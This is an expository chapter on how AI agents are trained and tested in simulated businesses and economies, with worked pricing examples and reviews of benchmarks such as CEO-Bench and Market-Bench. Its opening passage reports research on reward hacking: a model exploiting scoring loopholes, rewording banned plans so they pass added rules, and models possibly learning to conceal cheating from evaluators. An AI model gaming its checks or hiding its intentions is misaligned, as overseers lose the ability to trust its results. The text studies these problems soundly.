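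The two methods differed most on tests that let incomplete work pass. This was the engineers' most common choice of main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents' in 4.1%. Missing such tests is worrying for training, because a model can learn to exploit them. Several AI judges may also share a weakness, as the two that scored Suh and colleagues' assistants may have.

Reading a sample of the agent's runs can reveal problems that no automatic score shows, but small samples often miss rare ones. If 1% of runs contain a certain trick, a random sample of 64 has a 53% chance of containing none. A 95% chance of finding at least one requires about 300 runs. The sample must also include runs that scored well. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified concentrated on tasks that o3 often failed, which works well for finding tests that reject correct work but poorly for finding tests that accept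 bad work.

Liu and colleagues also tested several defences against loopholes. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring rules by 20 delayed the first successful loophole, but the model still found most of the known ones. Changes to the training method had little effect in the three rule systems tested. The most effective change made the model's plans less random and reduced the share of loopholes found from 70% to 57%, partly because the model explored less. When asked to review its own strategies, the model flagged only 37% of the loopholes.

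Closing each loophole as it appeared didn't stop the model from finding new ones either. In a longer run on the drug-patent rules, the model found 64 loopholes and the program added 58 new rules. Many of these rules banned the wording of a plan without removing the reason it worked, so the model could describe the same plan in words the rules allowed.

Detected cheating may fall only because a model has learned to hide it. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see. It credited OpenAI with not training the model on its written reasoning, since such training would have given the model a reason to conceal its intentions. METR says it could become more worried if later models appear much better behaved, because outside testers can't tell honesty from successful concealment without deep access to the developer's systems.

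## Business simulations and their models of demand

A simulated business avoids many of these scoring problems because its score can be the money in the bank at the end, and nobody has to judge whether the agent's plan was good. But that money comes from simulated customers, so the score means little unless they buy roughly as real customers would. Their purchases depend on the economic model, the part of a simulator that determines demand, prices, costs and the responses of other economic actors.

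### What one wrong number costs

A common formula for demand is

q = A·p^(−e),

where q is the number of units sold, p is the price and A is the number the shop would sell at a price of 1. The exponent e is the price elasticity, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If each unit costs 1 to supply, the profit is

(p − 1)·A·p^(−e).

For any e above 1, profit is highest at a price of e/(e − 1). This price doesn't depend on A, so only an error in e can lead to the wrong price.

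Suppose that the real elasticity is 2. The best price is then 2, and the profit is 0.25A. The table shows what happens if an agent finds the best price in a simulator with a different elasticity and then charges that price in the real shop.

| Elasticity in the simulator | Price the agent learns | Profit in the simulator | Real profit | Loss compared with the best price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11 | 0.72A | 0.08A | 67% |
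| 1.5 | 3 | 0.38A | 0.22A | 11% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25A | 0.25A | None |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.15A | 0.22A | 11% |

For kettles that cost the shop $20 each, the four prices would be $220, $60, $40 and $30.

The simulator with an elasticity of 1.1 also ranks the prices in the wrong order. It gives a profit of 0.72A at a price of 11 and 0.47A at a price of 2, while in reality the lower price earns three times as much. This is a simple case of model exploitation, caused by simulated customers who care too little about price.

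An elasticity of 3 causes an error that is harder to notice. Real profit is 50% higher than the simulator predicted, so an owner who compares the two will probably be pleased and leave the price alone, even though the shop is earning 11% less than it could.

Underestimating the elasticity is more dangerous than overestimating it. In this example, setting it 0.5 too low loses as much profit as setting it 1 too high. If it is set at 1 or below, simulated profit keeps rising with the price, so there is no best price and the agent will learn to charge the most the program allows. To keep the loss within 5%, the simulated elasticity has to be between about 1.63 and 2.58.

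### Inside CEO-Bench

A simulated company contains many more such numbers. In CEO-Bench, the fictional software firm that an agent runs for 500 days, nobody typed in an elasticity. The response to price comes from individual customers. When a new one appears, the program draws their traits at random from a distribution for one of 26 groups. These traits include the most the customer would pay each month, the lowest and highest quality they might insist on, and how quickly their demands rise with the price. According to Chen and colleagues, the quality a customer requires is

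q_min + (q_max − q_min)·ψ,

where ψ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the price as a share of the customer's budget. It blends two S-shaped curves, one for low prices and one for high prices. The customer subscribes if the price is within budget and the product is at least as good as required.

Suppose a customer's q_min is 20 and their q_max is 80, and ψ is 0.2 at $10 a month and 0.7 at $30. The customer requires a quality of 32 at $10 and 62 at $30, so they would buy a product with a quality of 50 at $10 but not at $30. If the company offers several plans, the customer takes the one whose quality exceeds their requirement at that plan's price by the most.

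The agent sees none of these traits. It has to infer them from a database of subscriptions, cancellations and support tickets, from complaints on a simulated social network, and from market research that it pays for and receives after a delay.

Another equation sets the expected number of potential customers each day. It adds up the effects of advertising and referrals, then multiplies the total by six factors: the company's reputation, the room left in the market, the season, the state of the economy, the public's reaction to the company's posts, and any temporary surge in demand. The program then draws the actual number at random. Because the factors are multiplied together, their errors compound. If each factor is 10% too high, the expected number is 77% too high.

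Many decisions take time to show results. Subscribers pay on monthly billing days, and research projects vary randomly in how long they take and how much improvement they produce. Customer satisfaction is a moving average, so a system failure still lowers it after the company has fixed the problem. In the best run by Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, cash fell from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30 and ended at $12.6 million.

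The rival in CEO-Bench is a much cruder part of the model. It has no prices or customers of its own, but from time to time it raises the quality that everyone expects. The rise is either a random amount or a fraction of the agent's general improvements (20% to 50% by default), whichever is larger. The rival is slower to copy improvements that the agent makes for one customer group. Removing the rival made the task much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But because the rival never cuts prices, an agent that practises here can't learn how to respond to a competitor that does.

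Chen and colleagues took the general form of several rules from published research. The idea that people demand more quality at a higher price follows a 1978 economics paper by Mussa and Rosen, and the extra weight on bad experiences follows Kahneman and Tversky's work on loss aversion. The designers chose the numbers in the equations themselves, and the paper describes no attempt to fit them to a company's records. Theory supports the direction of these effects, but the pricing example goes wrong because an effect with the right direction has the wrong size.

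The designers also acknowledge that the simulation leaves out fundraising, security and legal compliance, and that it represents the product by a single quality score because they found no reliable way to judge an agent's ideas for new features.

### A fixed rule against sixteen models

Chen and colleagues gave each of 16 language models three attempts. They also tested a simple program that doesn't use a language model. It keeps its three subscription prices fixed at $12, $25 and $55. It spends $6,000 a day improving the product for one customer group and, from day 20, $750 a day advertising to that group. Once a week, it adjusts computing capacity to match recent use.

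| | Cash at the end of the best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | $15.76 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 of 3 |

Of the other 12 models, eight finished their best run with between $33,000 and $75,000, and four went bankrupt every time.

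The fixed rule beat every model, but it had two advantages. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it and reported the best, using the same random seed (the number that determines a simulator's random events) as for the models. The rule also looked up the most effective advertising channel in a table that the agents couldn't see. It might therefore not win in a market it had not been tuned for. Still, the result shows that a company in CEO-Bench can do very well without reacting to its rival, the economy or its customers' complaints, although the designers included these to make adaptation necessary.

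The simulated market is also very generous. The fixed rule multiplied the company's money almost sixteenfold in 16 months. Chen and colleagues estimate that a company could finish with at most about $2.2 billion, though they don't claim to have a strategy that reaches this figure. The estimate assumes that the company wins and keeps customers in all 26 groups, then subtracts about half for delays and other friction. Few real companies with $1 million and no customers have such prospects. This may not matter much when comparing models, since they all face the same market, but it matters more in training, where the agent would learn from that market how profitable it is to spend on growth.

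Revisions to the benchmark have also changed its results greatly. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reported earlier scores of $47.15 million for Claude Fable 5, $27.8 million for Claude Opus 4.8 and $21.3 million for GPT-5.5, all of which beat the fixed rule. In the version revised in July 2026, GPT-5.5's best run ends with $33,260, while the rule's score is unchanged.

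One possible cause is how the simulation treats customers whose plan allows them less use than they want. The rule in the paper's main text subtracts a penalty from the quality they experience, whereas the rule in the appendix multiplies the whole quality by a factor that falls towards zero. Under the first rule, a company might save on computing by selling very small allowances and make up for the penalty elsewhere, which the second rule prevents. If the designers changed the rule between versions, some of the early profits may have come from model exploitation, but this is a guess.

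Luck can also affect scores, and CEO-Bench's main results use only one seed. *CEO Arena* (2026), another simulated market for AI-run companies, reports development results for three seeds. With the same settings, one company scored $20,850, $29,736 and $48,618. CEO Arena's documentation describes the market as "not an estimated model of a particular real economy".

### Vending machines and slogans

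Vending-Bench gives an agent a smaller business, a vending machine to stock and price. In the second version, the agent starts with $500 and has 365 days. Chen and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 finished five runs with an average of about $5,700. Once it had found workable suppliers and products, its money grew fairly steadily through restocking and selling. Mistakes in such a business show up within weeks, so an agent probably doesn't need to plan as far ahead as in CEO-Bench.

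Vending-Bench's makers keep its evaluation system closed. *EcoGym* (2026), by the AI Agent Team of the phone maker OPPO, is an open alternative with three businesses: a vending shop, a freelancer and an online content platform. The vending shop can stock products from a list of more than 600. Orders take a fixed time to arrive, and demand follows a logit model with hidden seasonal effects and price sensitivities.

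An ordinary logit model gives each option a score that falls as its price rises. Each option's share of customers is proportional to e^score, where e is about 2.718. If a kettle scores 1 and buying nothing scores 0, 73% of customers buy the kettle. If a higher price lowers the kettle's score to 0, half of them do. The result depends mainly on how many points each extra dollar takes off the score, which determines how sensitive customers are to price.

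For *EcoGym*, the OPPO team collected product information through Perplexity, an AI search engine, so the goods have some connection with real ones. Language models then made up the seasonal patterns and price elasticities. These guesses may be plausible, since a language model may have read published estimates. But 1.1 and 2 both look like reasonable elasticities, and an agent that learned to set prices using the wrong one could lose two-thirds of its profit.

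The models' scores depended heavily on the business. In the vending shop, GPT-5-Mini came last of 11 models, with an average net worth of $475 over five runs, while Gemini 3 Pro came first with $11,275. In the freelance test, GPT-5-Mini earned the most. This ranking is uncertain because the OPPO team ran the freelance test only once per model, but there is little reason to expect success in one simulated business to carry over even to another simulated one.

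Neither the vending shop nor CEO-Bench has competitors that set their own prices. Zheng, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Market-Bench*, put 20 language models in the same market as rival retailers. In each of six rounds, the retailers first bid for limited stock, with the highest bidders paying what they bid. They then set their prices and write a slogan. Each simulated buyer has a hidden description, such as that of a thrifty person or one who cares about ethics. A program measures how similar each slogan is to this description and gives the retailer a weight of

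exp(λ × similarity / τ),

where λ is the buyer's sensitivity to slogans and τ is a constant, set to 1. Retailers with higher weights have a better chance of being noticed. The buyer then buys from the cheapest retailer they have noticed that still has stock.

Real shoppers behave less extremely than the buyers in this market. Here, a retailer that undercuts a rival by one cent wins every buyer who has noticed both. If a buyer has noticed only one retailer, that retailer could charge almost anything, because the buying rule, as Zheng and colleagues state it, has no maximum price. An agent trained in this market might learn to undercut by tiny amounts, which would not help a shop whose customers choose by habit, distance or trust.

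The slogans probably had little effect on the results. Average similarity ranged only from 0.64 to 0.69 across the models, which changes the weight by about 5% for a buyer with a λ of 1. Profits differed far more. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned an average of 36,589 and GPT-4o earned 7,619. One version of Qwen3 earned nothing because it never produced a valid bid, so its score reflects its ability to follow a format more than its business sense.

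Market-Bench's designers chose its items, base prices, quantities and types of buyer, and set total demand at 95% of supply. As their makers describe them, none of these three simulators bases its customers' response to price on sales records.

### When the market's design produces the result

The rules of a simulated market can also produce an effect that people credit to the agents or to a policy. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, found this in their own work. They simulated hotel bookings, with the same language model playing both buyer and seller, to test two rules for protecting buyers. One rule stopped the seller from asking about the buyer's budget, urgency or alternatives. The other stopped the seller from forcing extras such as breakfast or late checkout into the basic price.

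They measured welfare, which is the value of the booking to the buyer, minus the seller's cost, minus what the buyer would have gained by going elsewhere. The price does not affect this total, because it only moves money from the buyer to the seller. If a breakfast is worth $8 to a guest and costs the hotel $12, including it reduces welfare by $4 whatever the hotel charges.

The first version of the simulation changed how people shopped when it added the two rules, so the rules alone may not explain why welfare rose with all three sizes of model. Without the rules, the seller offered one package, which the buyer had to take or leave. With them, the seller listed optional extras separately, and a program chose the best combination for the buyer. Zhu and Chang reran the test with the second procedure in every case.

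| Model size | Apparent gain in welfare, first version | Gain with the same shopping procedure | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 87.4 | 7.2 | −8.1 to 23.8 |
| 3 billion | 35.0 | −13.9 | −26.2 to −5.2 |
| 14 billion | 28.8 | 23.8 | −1.5 to 56.6 |

Most of the smallest model's gain had therefore come from the shopping procedure. The largest model's remaining gain was also unreliable. Its four biggest gains with individual buyers averaged 229, but when the researchers ran three new conversations for each of those buyers, with and without the rules, the average fell to 37.6. The confidence interval included zero.

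The simulated seller may not have been pursuing profit at all. When the researchers told it to push harder for profit, it asked more prying questions but earned less, 33.8 compared with 57.5 under the standard instructions. This check covered only three buyers, with two conversations each, so it doesn't show that such instructions usually backfire. It does mean that a prompt to maximise profit isn't enough reason to call the seller a profit-maximiser.

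Finally, Zhu and Chang replaced the language model with two fixed programs. The first always makes the most profitable offer, which includes exactly the extras that are worth more than they cost, at a price that takes the whole benefit. With this seller, the two rules gave buyers 44.0 more but cost the seller 68.5, so welfare fell by 24.5. The second forces buyers to take extras that cost more than they are worth. Here the rules again gave buyers 44.0 more but cost the seller only 25.3, so welfare rose by 18.7. Whether the rules raise welfare therefore depends on the kind of seller the designer assumes.

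This is a problem of construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Zhu and Chang propose four checks before drawing conclusions from such a market. The agents must respond to their incentives, only the policy under study may differ between the groups, the effect must be larger than the random variation between conversations, and the accounts must cover both sides. They conclude that their own study doesn't settle whether the two rules work.

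Training environments need the same checks. If the simulated kettle shop can sell kettles only with a warranty included, its agent can't discover that customers would prefer to buy the two separately. The agent would seem to prefer bundles only because the simulation doesn't let it sell kettles alone.

### Checks that a wrong simulator can pass

The easiest way to validate simulated customers is to check whether they follow known economic regularities, such as buying less when the price goes up. RetailSim, published in April 2026, tests its simulated buyers against such regularities. These tests can catch serious errors, such as a forecast, based on confounded records, that kettles will sell better at higher prices.

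But all four simulators in the pricing example would pass this check, including the one that leads to a price of 11, because sales fall as the price rises in each of them. A useful check would also test how steeply sales fall. Published elasticities for similar products can help only if they are precise enough. In the example, a range of 1 to 3 would be far too wide.

A company with its own sales records can estimate the elasticity directly. For two prices, the estimate is

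e = −ln(q₁/q₂) / ln(p₁/p₂),

where q₁ and q₂ are average daily sales at prices p₁ and p₂. The difficulty is that sales also vary by chance. Suppose the shop sells six kettles a day at $30, the real elasticity is 2, and customers arrive independently of one another. Comparing $30 with $33 until the estimate has a standard error of 0.25 would take about 650 days at each price, or three and a half years in all. Comparing $30 with $45 would take about 53 days at each. Small, safe price changes therefore teach a small shop almost nothing.

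Even a precise estimate of elasticity applies only near the prices the shop has tried. Suppose two simulators both predict six sales a day at $30 and an elasticity of 2 at that price. One assumes that elasticity is constant, and the other assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises. At $31, they predict 5.62 and 5.60 sales a day, a difference too small for a shop to detect. Yet if each kettle costs the shop $20, the best price is $40 in the first simulator and $32.50 in the second. If the straight line is correct, charging $40 earns a profit of $40 a day, compared with $62.50 at the best price.

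The shop can check for this problem by holding back all the days with the highest prices, fitting the model to the rest and seeing whether it predicts sales on the days held back. Testing the model on a random selection of past days won't reveal the problem, because those days have the same narrow range of prices as the days used to fit it. If the records contain no high prices, the shop has to try some.

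### Field trials

In a field trial, a shop varies its prices at random and records the sales, which avoids the confounding in ordinary sales records. The results can then be used to correct the simulator's price elasticity of demand before training starts.

A second trial should test the trained policy, which may choose prices and offers that the first trial didn't include. The fairest comparison is to run the new and old policies in similar shops, or on randomly chosen weeks, and measure real profit. Some developers have gone further and let agents run real shops.

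Field trials have limits too. A month-long trial is too short to show whether high prices drive away regular customers over a year. Rivals may ignore a trial in one shop but might well respond if every branch adopted the policy. Customers may also change their habits once they understand how the agent sets prices, as the Lucas critique warns. Longer and larger trials capture these effects better, but they lose more money if the policy is bad. A simulator can reduce the number of policies that need a real trial, but it cannot remove the need for trials altogether.

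### Replaying a company's records

A company's history can also serve as the environment. The program gives the agent the company's files as they stood on some date, prompts it for a decision, and then reveals what happened next. The company OOAK sells environments based on this kind of replay.

Replay is accurate about events that the agent couldn't have influenced, such as a late shipment, a change in the exchange rate or a new tax. It also preserves awkward details that a designer might not invent. An agent that must find an unpaid invoice or predict next month's cash can learn a lot from replay, because the correct answer is in the records.

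Replaying records becomes a problem when the agent's decision differs from the company's. If the manager charged $30 and the agent chooses $45, the records contain six sales at $30 but no information about demand at $45. The environment could reward the agent for matching the manager, but then, as with imitation, the agent would lose points for any improvement. A model could instead estimate the missing sales, but then the replay contains a demand equation after all, and someone has to validate it.

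If the company made some of its choices at random, statistics offers a partial solution. Let b(a) be the probability with which the company chose action a, and π(a) the probability with which the agent would choose it. The agent's expected profit is then approximately the average of

r × π(a) / b(a)

over all recorded days, where r is the day's profit. Suppose the shop charged $30 on 90% of days and $45 on the other 10%, chosen at random. To evaluate a policy of always charging $45, the formula ignores the $30 days and counts each $45 day ten times. The estimate is correct on average, though it rests on only a tenth of the data.

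This formula works for separate daily decisions but soon fails for a strategy that spans many days. If high prices slowly drive customers away, the shop needs to know what a whole month at $45 would do, and the chance that its random prices produced 30 days in a row at that price is one in 10³⁰. Most companies also don't set prices at random. If the shop never charged $45, b(a) is zero and the formula has no days to count, however many years of records the shop has.

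## Models of a whole economy

When a shop learns to price differently, its customers, suppliers and rivals may all change what they do in response, whereas gravity stays the same when a robot learns to walk differently. In a whole economy, these responses affect one another, because one household's spending is a firm's income, which the firm uses to pay another household's wages.

The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of a simulated economy depend on the decision rules of everyone except the agent. If those people adjust to the agent's policy π, the probabilities also depend on π and become P_π(s′ | s, a). A simulator can then be exact under the old policy (error δ = 0) and badly wrong under the new one, and measuring δ before the change won't reveal this.

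*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) points out two further difficulties. Economic policies can take months or years to take effect, and few datasets record how households, firms and markets all respond to the same event. National accounts provide a handful of numbers a year, far less data than the dense sequence of frames a video model can learn from.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas criticized how economists judged proposed policies. They used equations fitted to past data, such as one that predicts household spending from income. Lucas argued that an equation fitted under one policy may fail under another, because a new policy changes what people expect and therefore what it makes sense for them to do.

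Suppose the kettle shop sells six kettles a day at $30. Each costs the shop $20, so it earns $420 in a seven-day week. One Friday the owner cuts the price to $27 without warning and sells 12, which raises that day's profit from $60 to $84. A simulator fitted to these records predicts that repeating the discount every Friday will earn $444 a week. But customers soon learn the pattern. If two of the six customers on each of the other days wait for Friday, the shop sells four kettles on each of those days and 24 on Friday. It then earns 6 × $40 + 24 × $7 = $408 a week, less than the $420 it earned without discounts.

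Many economists responded by modelling the reasons behind people's decisions. In such a model, each customer might weigh the $3 saving against the trouble of waiting, and the computer would recalculate who waits under each schedule of sales. This solves the problem only if the model accurately represents what people want, can do and expect.

### Can language-model agents escape it?

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, 2023) proposed using language models as stand-ins for people in economic experiments. The models were trained on a great deal of text in which people discuss what to buy, how to bargain and what to do when prices rise. A later version, written with Apostolos Filippas and Benjamin Manning, argues that such agents are less vulnerable to the Lucas critique than older simulated people. A traditional simulated household follows whatever rule a programmer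 gave it, such as spending 80% of its income, whereas a language model can process a description of a new tax and reason about how to respond.

An advantage of language-model customers over a fixed demand equation is that they may well decide to wait if they hear about a Friday sale. But the shop needs to know how many of its real customers will wait, and a language model that reasons sensibly about waiting can still get that number wrong.

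Horton and his co-authors illustrate this risk with a language model that other researchers trained on taxi rides in New York. It predicted routes accurately, but the street map implied by its predictions omitted real streets and included imaginary ones, and it did much worse when drivers had to make detours. A change of policy would test a model of an economy in a similar way. Horton and his co-authors think clear instructions can partly make up for such gaps, but they accept that no statistical method can guarantee accuracy in a new setting without a correct causal model.

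In one of their own experiments, they tested a change of policy by asking 43 language models to hire a dishwasher. One applicant had no experience and asked for $13 an hour, while the other had a year's experience and asked for between $12 and $17. In half the cases, a minimum wage raised every request below $15 to $15. When the prompt gave $12 as the typical wage, the minimum increased the average wage of the person hired by $1.98 and their average experience by about three months. An earlier field experiment with real employers also found a shift towards more productive workers.

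However, a fixed rule gives almost the same result. If an employer always picks the experienced applicant when the extra cost is at most $1 an hour, the minimum wage raises the average wage by $2.17 and average experience by four months over the six wage requests in the experiment. The agents also didn't need to reason about the policy, because it wasn't in the prompt and they saw only the applicants' new wage requests. And since the agents had to hire someone, the experiment couldn't show whether a minimum wage reduces hiring.

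The size of the response also depended on whether the prompt included the typical wage. Without it, the gain in experience was one month instead of three. The experiment therefore supports using language models to suggest which way people might respond, but it doesn't show that the models escape the Lucas critique.

### Economic world models

A simulator that covers households, firms and markets together is sometimes called an economic world model. Lin William Cong introduced this class of models in 2025. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Cong co-wrote, says he also proposed a condition for using them, called data-driven generative equilibrium. Roughly, a model used to judge a new policy must fit the data that the economy would produce under that policy. In the kettle shop, a customer model trained on surprise sales fails this condition once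 sales are regular. The condition is hard to meet because those data don't exist until someone tries the policy.

Han and colleagues turn the idea into a software design. Each step of their simulated economy has five parts. If the government raises the tax on kettles, for example, households and shops first revise their beliefs about future prices. They then choose what to buy, sell or charge, and their cash and stocks change. Adding up their choices gives the new prices and total sales. Finally, the rules may change, for instance if the government drops an unpopular tax.

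They sort existing simulators into six levels.

| Level | What the simulator adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | People and firms that follow fixed rules |
| 2 | Rules that adapt through methods such as reinforcement learning |
| 3 | Language models that play people and firms, with beliefs and memory |
| 4 | People and firms that acquire lasting new skills and strategies |
| 5 | Laws, contracts or market rules that change in response to events |
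| 6 | Continual correction from new real-world data |

A survey of the field's progress collected 7,836 candidate papers published between 1950 and April 2026. Language models screened and classified them, and people checked the doubtful cases. Of the 737 that qualified as economic world models, most were at levels 1 to 3, few were at levels 4 and 5, and almost none were at level 6.

The levels describe what a simulator can do, not how accurate it is. A level 1 model fitted to a shop's sales records may predict the shop's customers better than a level 4 model whose shoppers keep learning habits that no real shopper has. Only level 6 requires regular comparison with reality, so the shortage of work at that level matters most for training.

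Han and colleagues also propose a cycle in which agents train in a simulated economy and then become its inhabitants, to make it a better training ground for the next agents. Training for profit makes agents better at earning profit, whereas the simulation would improve if they behaved more like real people and firms. Expert traders, for example, are a poor model of shopkeepers who act mostly out of habit. The agents will also adapt to any errors in the original simulation.

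### A model of American households

Mi and colleagues built an economic world model of the United States from two kinds of data. Neural networks learned how households adjust their spending and working hours from a government survey that interviews the same households repeatedly. Standard economic equations then combined these decisions into national totals. Output, for example, is

Y = Z·K^α·L^(1−α),

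where K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, Z is productivity, and α sets how much capital matters relative to labour.

The researchers trained the networks on survey records from 2014 to 2018 and tested them on records from 2020 to 2024. The simulated distribution of household spending overlapped with the real one by 94.9%. To calculate the overlap, they divided spending into ranges, took the smaller of the simulated and real shares of households in each range, and added those smaller shares together. For example, if 30% of real households spend little, 40% a moderate amount and 30% a lot, and the simulated shares are 35%, 40% and 25%, the overlap is 30 + 40 + 25 = 95%.

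This figure is less impressive than it looks, because each prediction starts from what the same household actually spent at an earlier interview. The networks had to predict only the change, which they did much less well. Their errors imply that they explained about 22% of the variation in how spending changed between interviews and 11% of the variation in how working hours changed. When household income fell, the median predicted drop in spending was more than twice the real one. The networks also predicted too few people out of work. In the survey, 24% of people worked no hours, but only 7% of the predictions were low enough to count as zero.

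To fit the national equations, a search program tried about 500 combinations of settings against data for 2015 to 2019. In the simulations used for the search, the best combination had a 45% smaller error than the initial settings. Its error was 33% smaller in new simulations of the same years and 17% smaller for 2020 to 2025. Much of the 45% improvement therefore came from fitting chance features of the search or of 2015 to 2019.

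The model's one-year forecasts for 2024 were within 0.8% of the actual levels of output, consumption and productive capital. But Mi and colleagues had reset the model to the actual figures for 2023 and refitted it to the latest five years of data, and national totals seldom change much in a year. US output grew by about 2.8% in 2024, so adding 2.5% to the 2023 figure would have given a forecast that was off by only 0.3%.

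In a harder test, the model started in 2014 and ran without being reset. Its predictions for 2020 to 2024 were off by about 2.5% for the level of output and about 7% for the level of consumption, both smaller errors than those of a model that economist Mark Gertler published in 1999. For yearly output growth, though, the typical errors were almost identical, at 2.71 percentage points for the new model and 2.66 for Gertler's. Neither model predicted the fall in output in 2020.

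No economic model could be expected to predict a pandemic, so the researchers also made the people in theirs work 8% fewer hours than planned in 2020. Output and consumption then fell, as they did in reality, and recovered the next year. Simulated output grew by 5.2% in the recovery, close to the real 6.1%, but simulated consumption grew by 3.1%, compared with 8.5% in reality. These results are useful evidence about how a shock spreads, but the fall in output is weak evidence because less labour always means less output in the model's production equation.

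### A gain that exists only in the model

Mi and colleagues then used the economic model to plan tax policy. A language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek proposed policies, simulated each one and picked the best. In a scenario with an epidemic, national output in 2025 was 10.29% higher than when the language model chose taxes without running simulations. Without an epidemic, it was 8.89% higher.

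These gains occurred in the same model that the planner had used to choose its policies, so they are almost no evidence of what the policies would do in the real United States.

There is also reason to doubt the gain because it may depend on working hours, which the household networks predicted worst. The planner mostly chose lower income taxes, and simulated people responded by working 15.28% more hours. With an α of about 0.31, the production equation turns that much extra labour into 10.3% more output, so the longer hours could account for the entire gain. If the networks overstate how much people respond to taxes, the result is a case of model exploitation.

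The Lucas critique applies here too. The networks learned from households that lived under the taxes of 2014 to 2018, and their decision rules stayed fixed when the planner changed those taxes. A separate experiment with government borrowing shows how much this kind of assumption can matter. When the government borrowed heavily in the early years, consumption rose at first both in this model and in Gertler's. But output rose by 0.1% in this model and fell by 0.5% in Gertler's, where the stock of capital shrank. The paper acknowledges that the comparison can't show which is right.

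The results depend on the planner's objective as much as on the model of the economy. Changing the objective from maximising output to maximising welfare led the planner to raise taxes, and simulated output fell by 11%.

### A simulated town in Nepal

In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026), language models made all the residents' decisions. The simulation placed 100 agents in a copy of the lakeside district of Pokhara, a tourist town in Nepal, with 762 businesses at their real locations. The agents worked shifts, bought things and talked to one another, and some owned businesses and could set prices and wages. The program tracked every rupee. Most runs lasted two simulated weeks.

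In one experiment, 20 agents chosen at random each received 5,000 rupees, about a fifth of a typical agent's wealth. Thirteen simulated days later, they still held 96.7% of the gift. A separate count of their purchases showed that they had spent 200 rupees more than the other agents (4% of the gift), a difference that could have been due to chance.

Regmi and colleagues cite research that puts the usual figure for human households at 20% to 50%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because one of the cited studies, on the 2001 US tax rebates, measured spending over three months, which gave people much longer to spend the money. Also, the only purchase action the researchers name is buying food, and few people would spend a windfall mainly on extra meals. The gap is still large enough to make the town a poor place to test cash payments, whether the agents or the limited shopping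 caused it.

Money from tourists also stopped circulating once it reached the businesses. Raising arrivals from one every two hours to six an hour increased business revenue 4.6-fold. Total wages rose by only 3%, which could have been chance, and owners changed the prices of about 0.3% of menu items whether tourists were few or many. The extra revenue almost exactly equaled the extra tourist spending, so residents' spending did not noticeably increase. In a real resort, busy restaurants would probably hire more staff or raise their prices, and the staff would spend their wages.

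The agents could change prices but did so only about 18 times in about 28,000 actions per run. Regmi and colleagues suggest that reminding owners they could raise wages might change the result, but they didn't test this.

Another result counts against the idea that language-model agents adapt to new rules by reasoning about them. The software limited how many conversations an agent could join, and about 97% of invitations to talk failed, mostly for this reason. In one run the agents received 3,894 plain messages explaining the limit, about 39 each, and showed no measurable tendency to stop trying. Agents that behave this way are not a good model of how people respond to new rules.

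Changing the language model affected all eight outcomes the researchers compared. In nine pairs of otherwise matching runs, replacing Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b moved each outcome in the same direction every time. With gpt-oss-20b, median wealth was 23% lower, and 62% more agents moved between the richer and poorer fifths of the population. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, but six pairs of runs may be too few to reveal a moderate effect.

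Some of the difference between the two models is probably due to skill rather than economic behaviour, because failed economic actions more than doubled with gpt-oss-20b. Either way, the designer's choice of model partly determines how rich the town's residents are. An agent trained in one version of the town could therefore learn lessons that fail in the other, and the experiment doesn't show which model behaves more like the people of Pokhara.

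How much social mobility the town seemed to have also depended on the length of the simulation. After two weeks, the correlation between the agents' first and last wealth rankings was 0.96, which suggested almost no mobility. The correlation fell to 0.83 after 12 weeks and to 0.75 in the single run of 26 weeks.

### When every firm uses the same strategy

Even a perfect simulation of one firm's market can mislead if the other firms later adopt the same agent. Suppose ten kettle shops on one street together sell 60 kettles a day, whatever they charge. At first they all charge $30 and make a profit of $10 per kettle, so each sells six and earns $60 a day. An agent at one shop then discovers that charging $28 would attract 2.25 times as many customers as each shop charging $30. If the other nine kept their prices at $30, that shop would sell 12 kettles a day and earn $96. But once all ten adopt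 the agent and charge $28, each sells six again and earns only $48.

If k shops use the agent's strategy, each of them sells 135/(10 + 1.25k) kettles a day and earns $8 on each.

| Shops using the strategy | Daily profit of each of these shops | Daily profit of each other shop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $60 |
| 1 | $96 | $53 |
| 5 | $66 | $37 |
| 9 | $51 | $28 |
| 10 | $48 | – |

The strategy raises the first shop's profit by 60%, but it lowers everyone's by 20% once all ten shops use it. The first shop gained mainly by taking customers from its neighbours, which stops working when they use the same strategy. A shop that then went back to a price of $30 would earn $28 instead of $48. Customers are better off because they pay $2 less for each kettle.

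A field trial can miss this too. If five shops chosen at random try the strategy, they earn $29 a day more than the other five, but only $6 more than they earned before. Most of the difference comes from lost earnings at the comparison shops.

A simulator can represent wide adoption by putting copies of the trained agent in the rival shops and training again. The copies may keep undercutting one another until the price is close to $20, or they may learn that a price cut today leads to lower prices everywhere tomorrow, and settle on high prices. Han and colleagues list such collusion among the dangers that economic world models could help to detect, along with instability and failures that spread from one firm to another.

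### Three ways to test a simulated economy

Researchers test economy-wide simulators in three main ways, and a good result means something different in each.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Known regularities | The simulated economy avoids some obvious mistakes | Whether the effects are the right size, and whether the designer built them in |
| Forecasts | The model can follow the economy while behaviour stays much the same | Whether it would predict the effects of a new policy |
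| Responses to interventions | The model predicts the effect of a particular change | Whether it would do so for other changes or on a larger scale |

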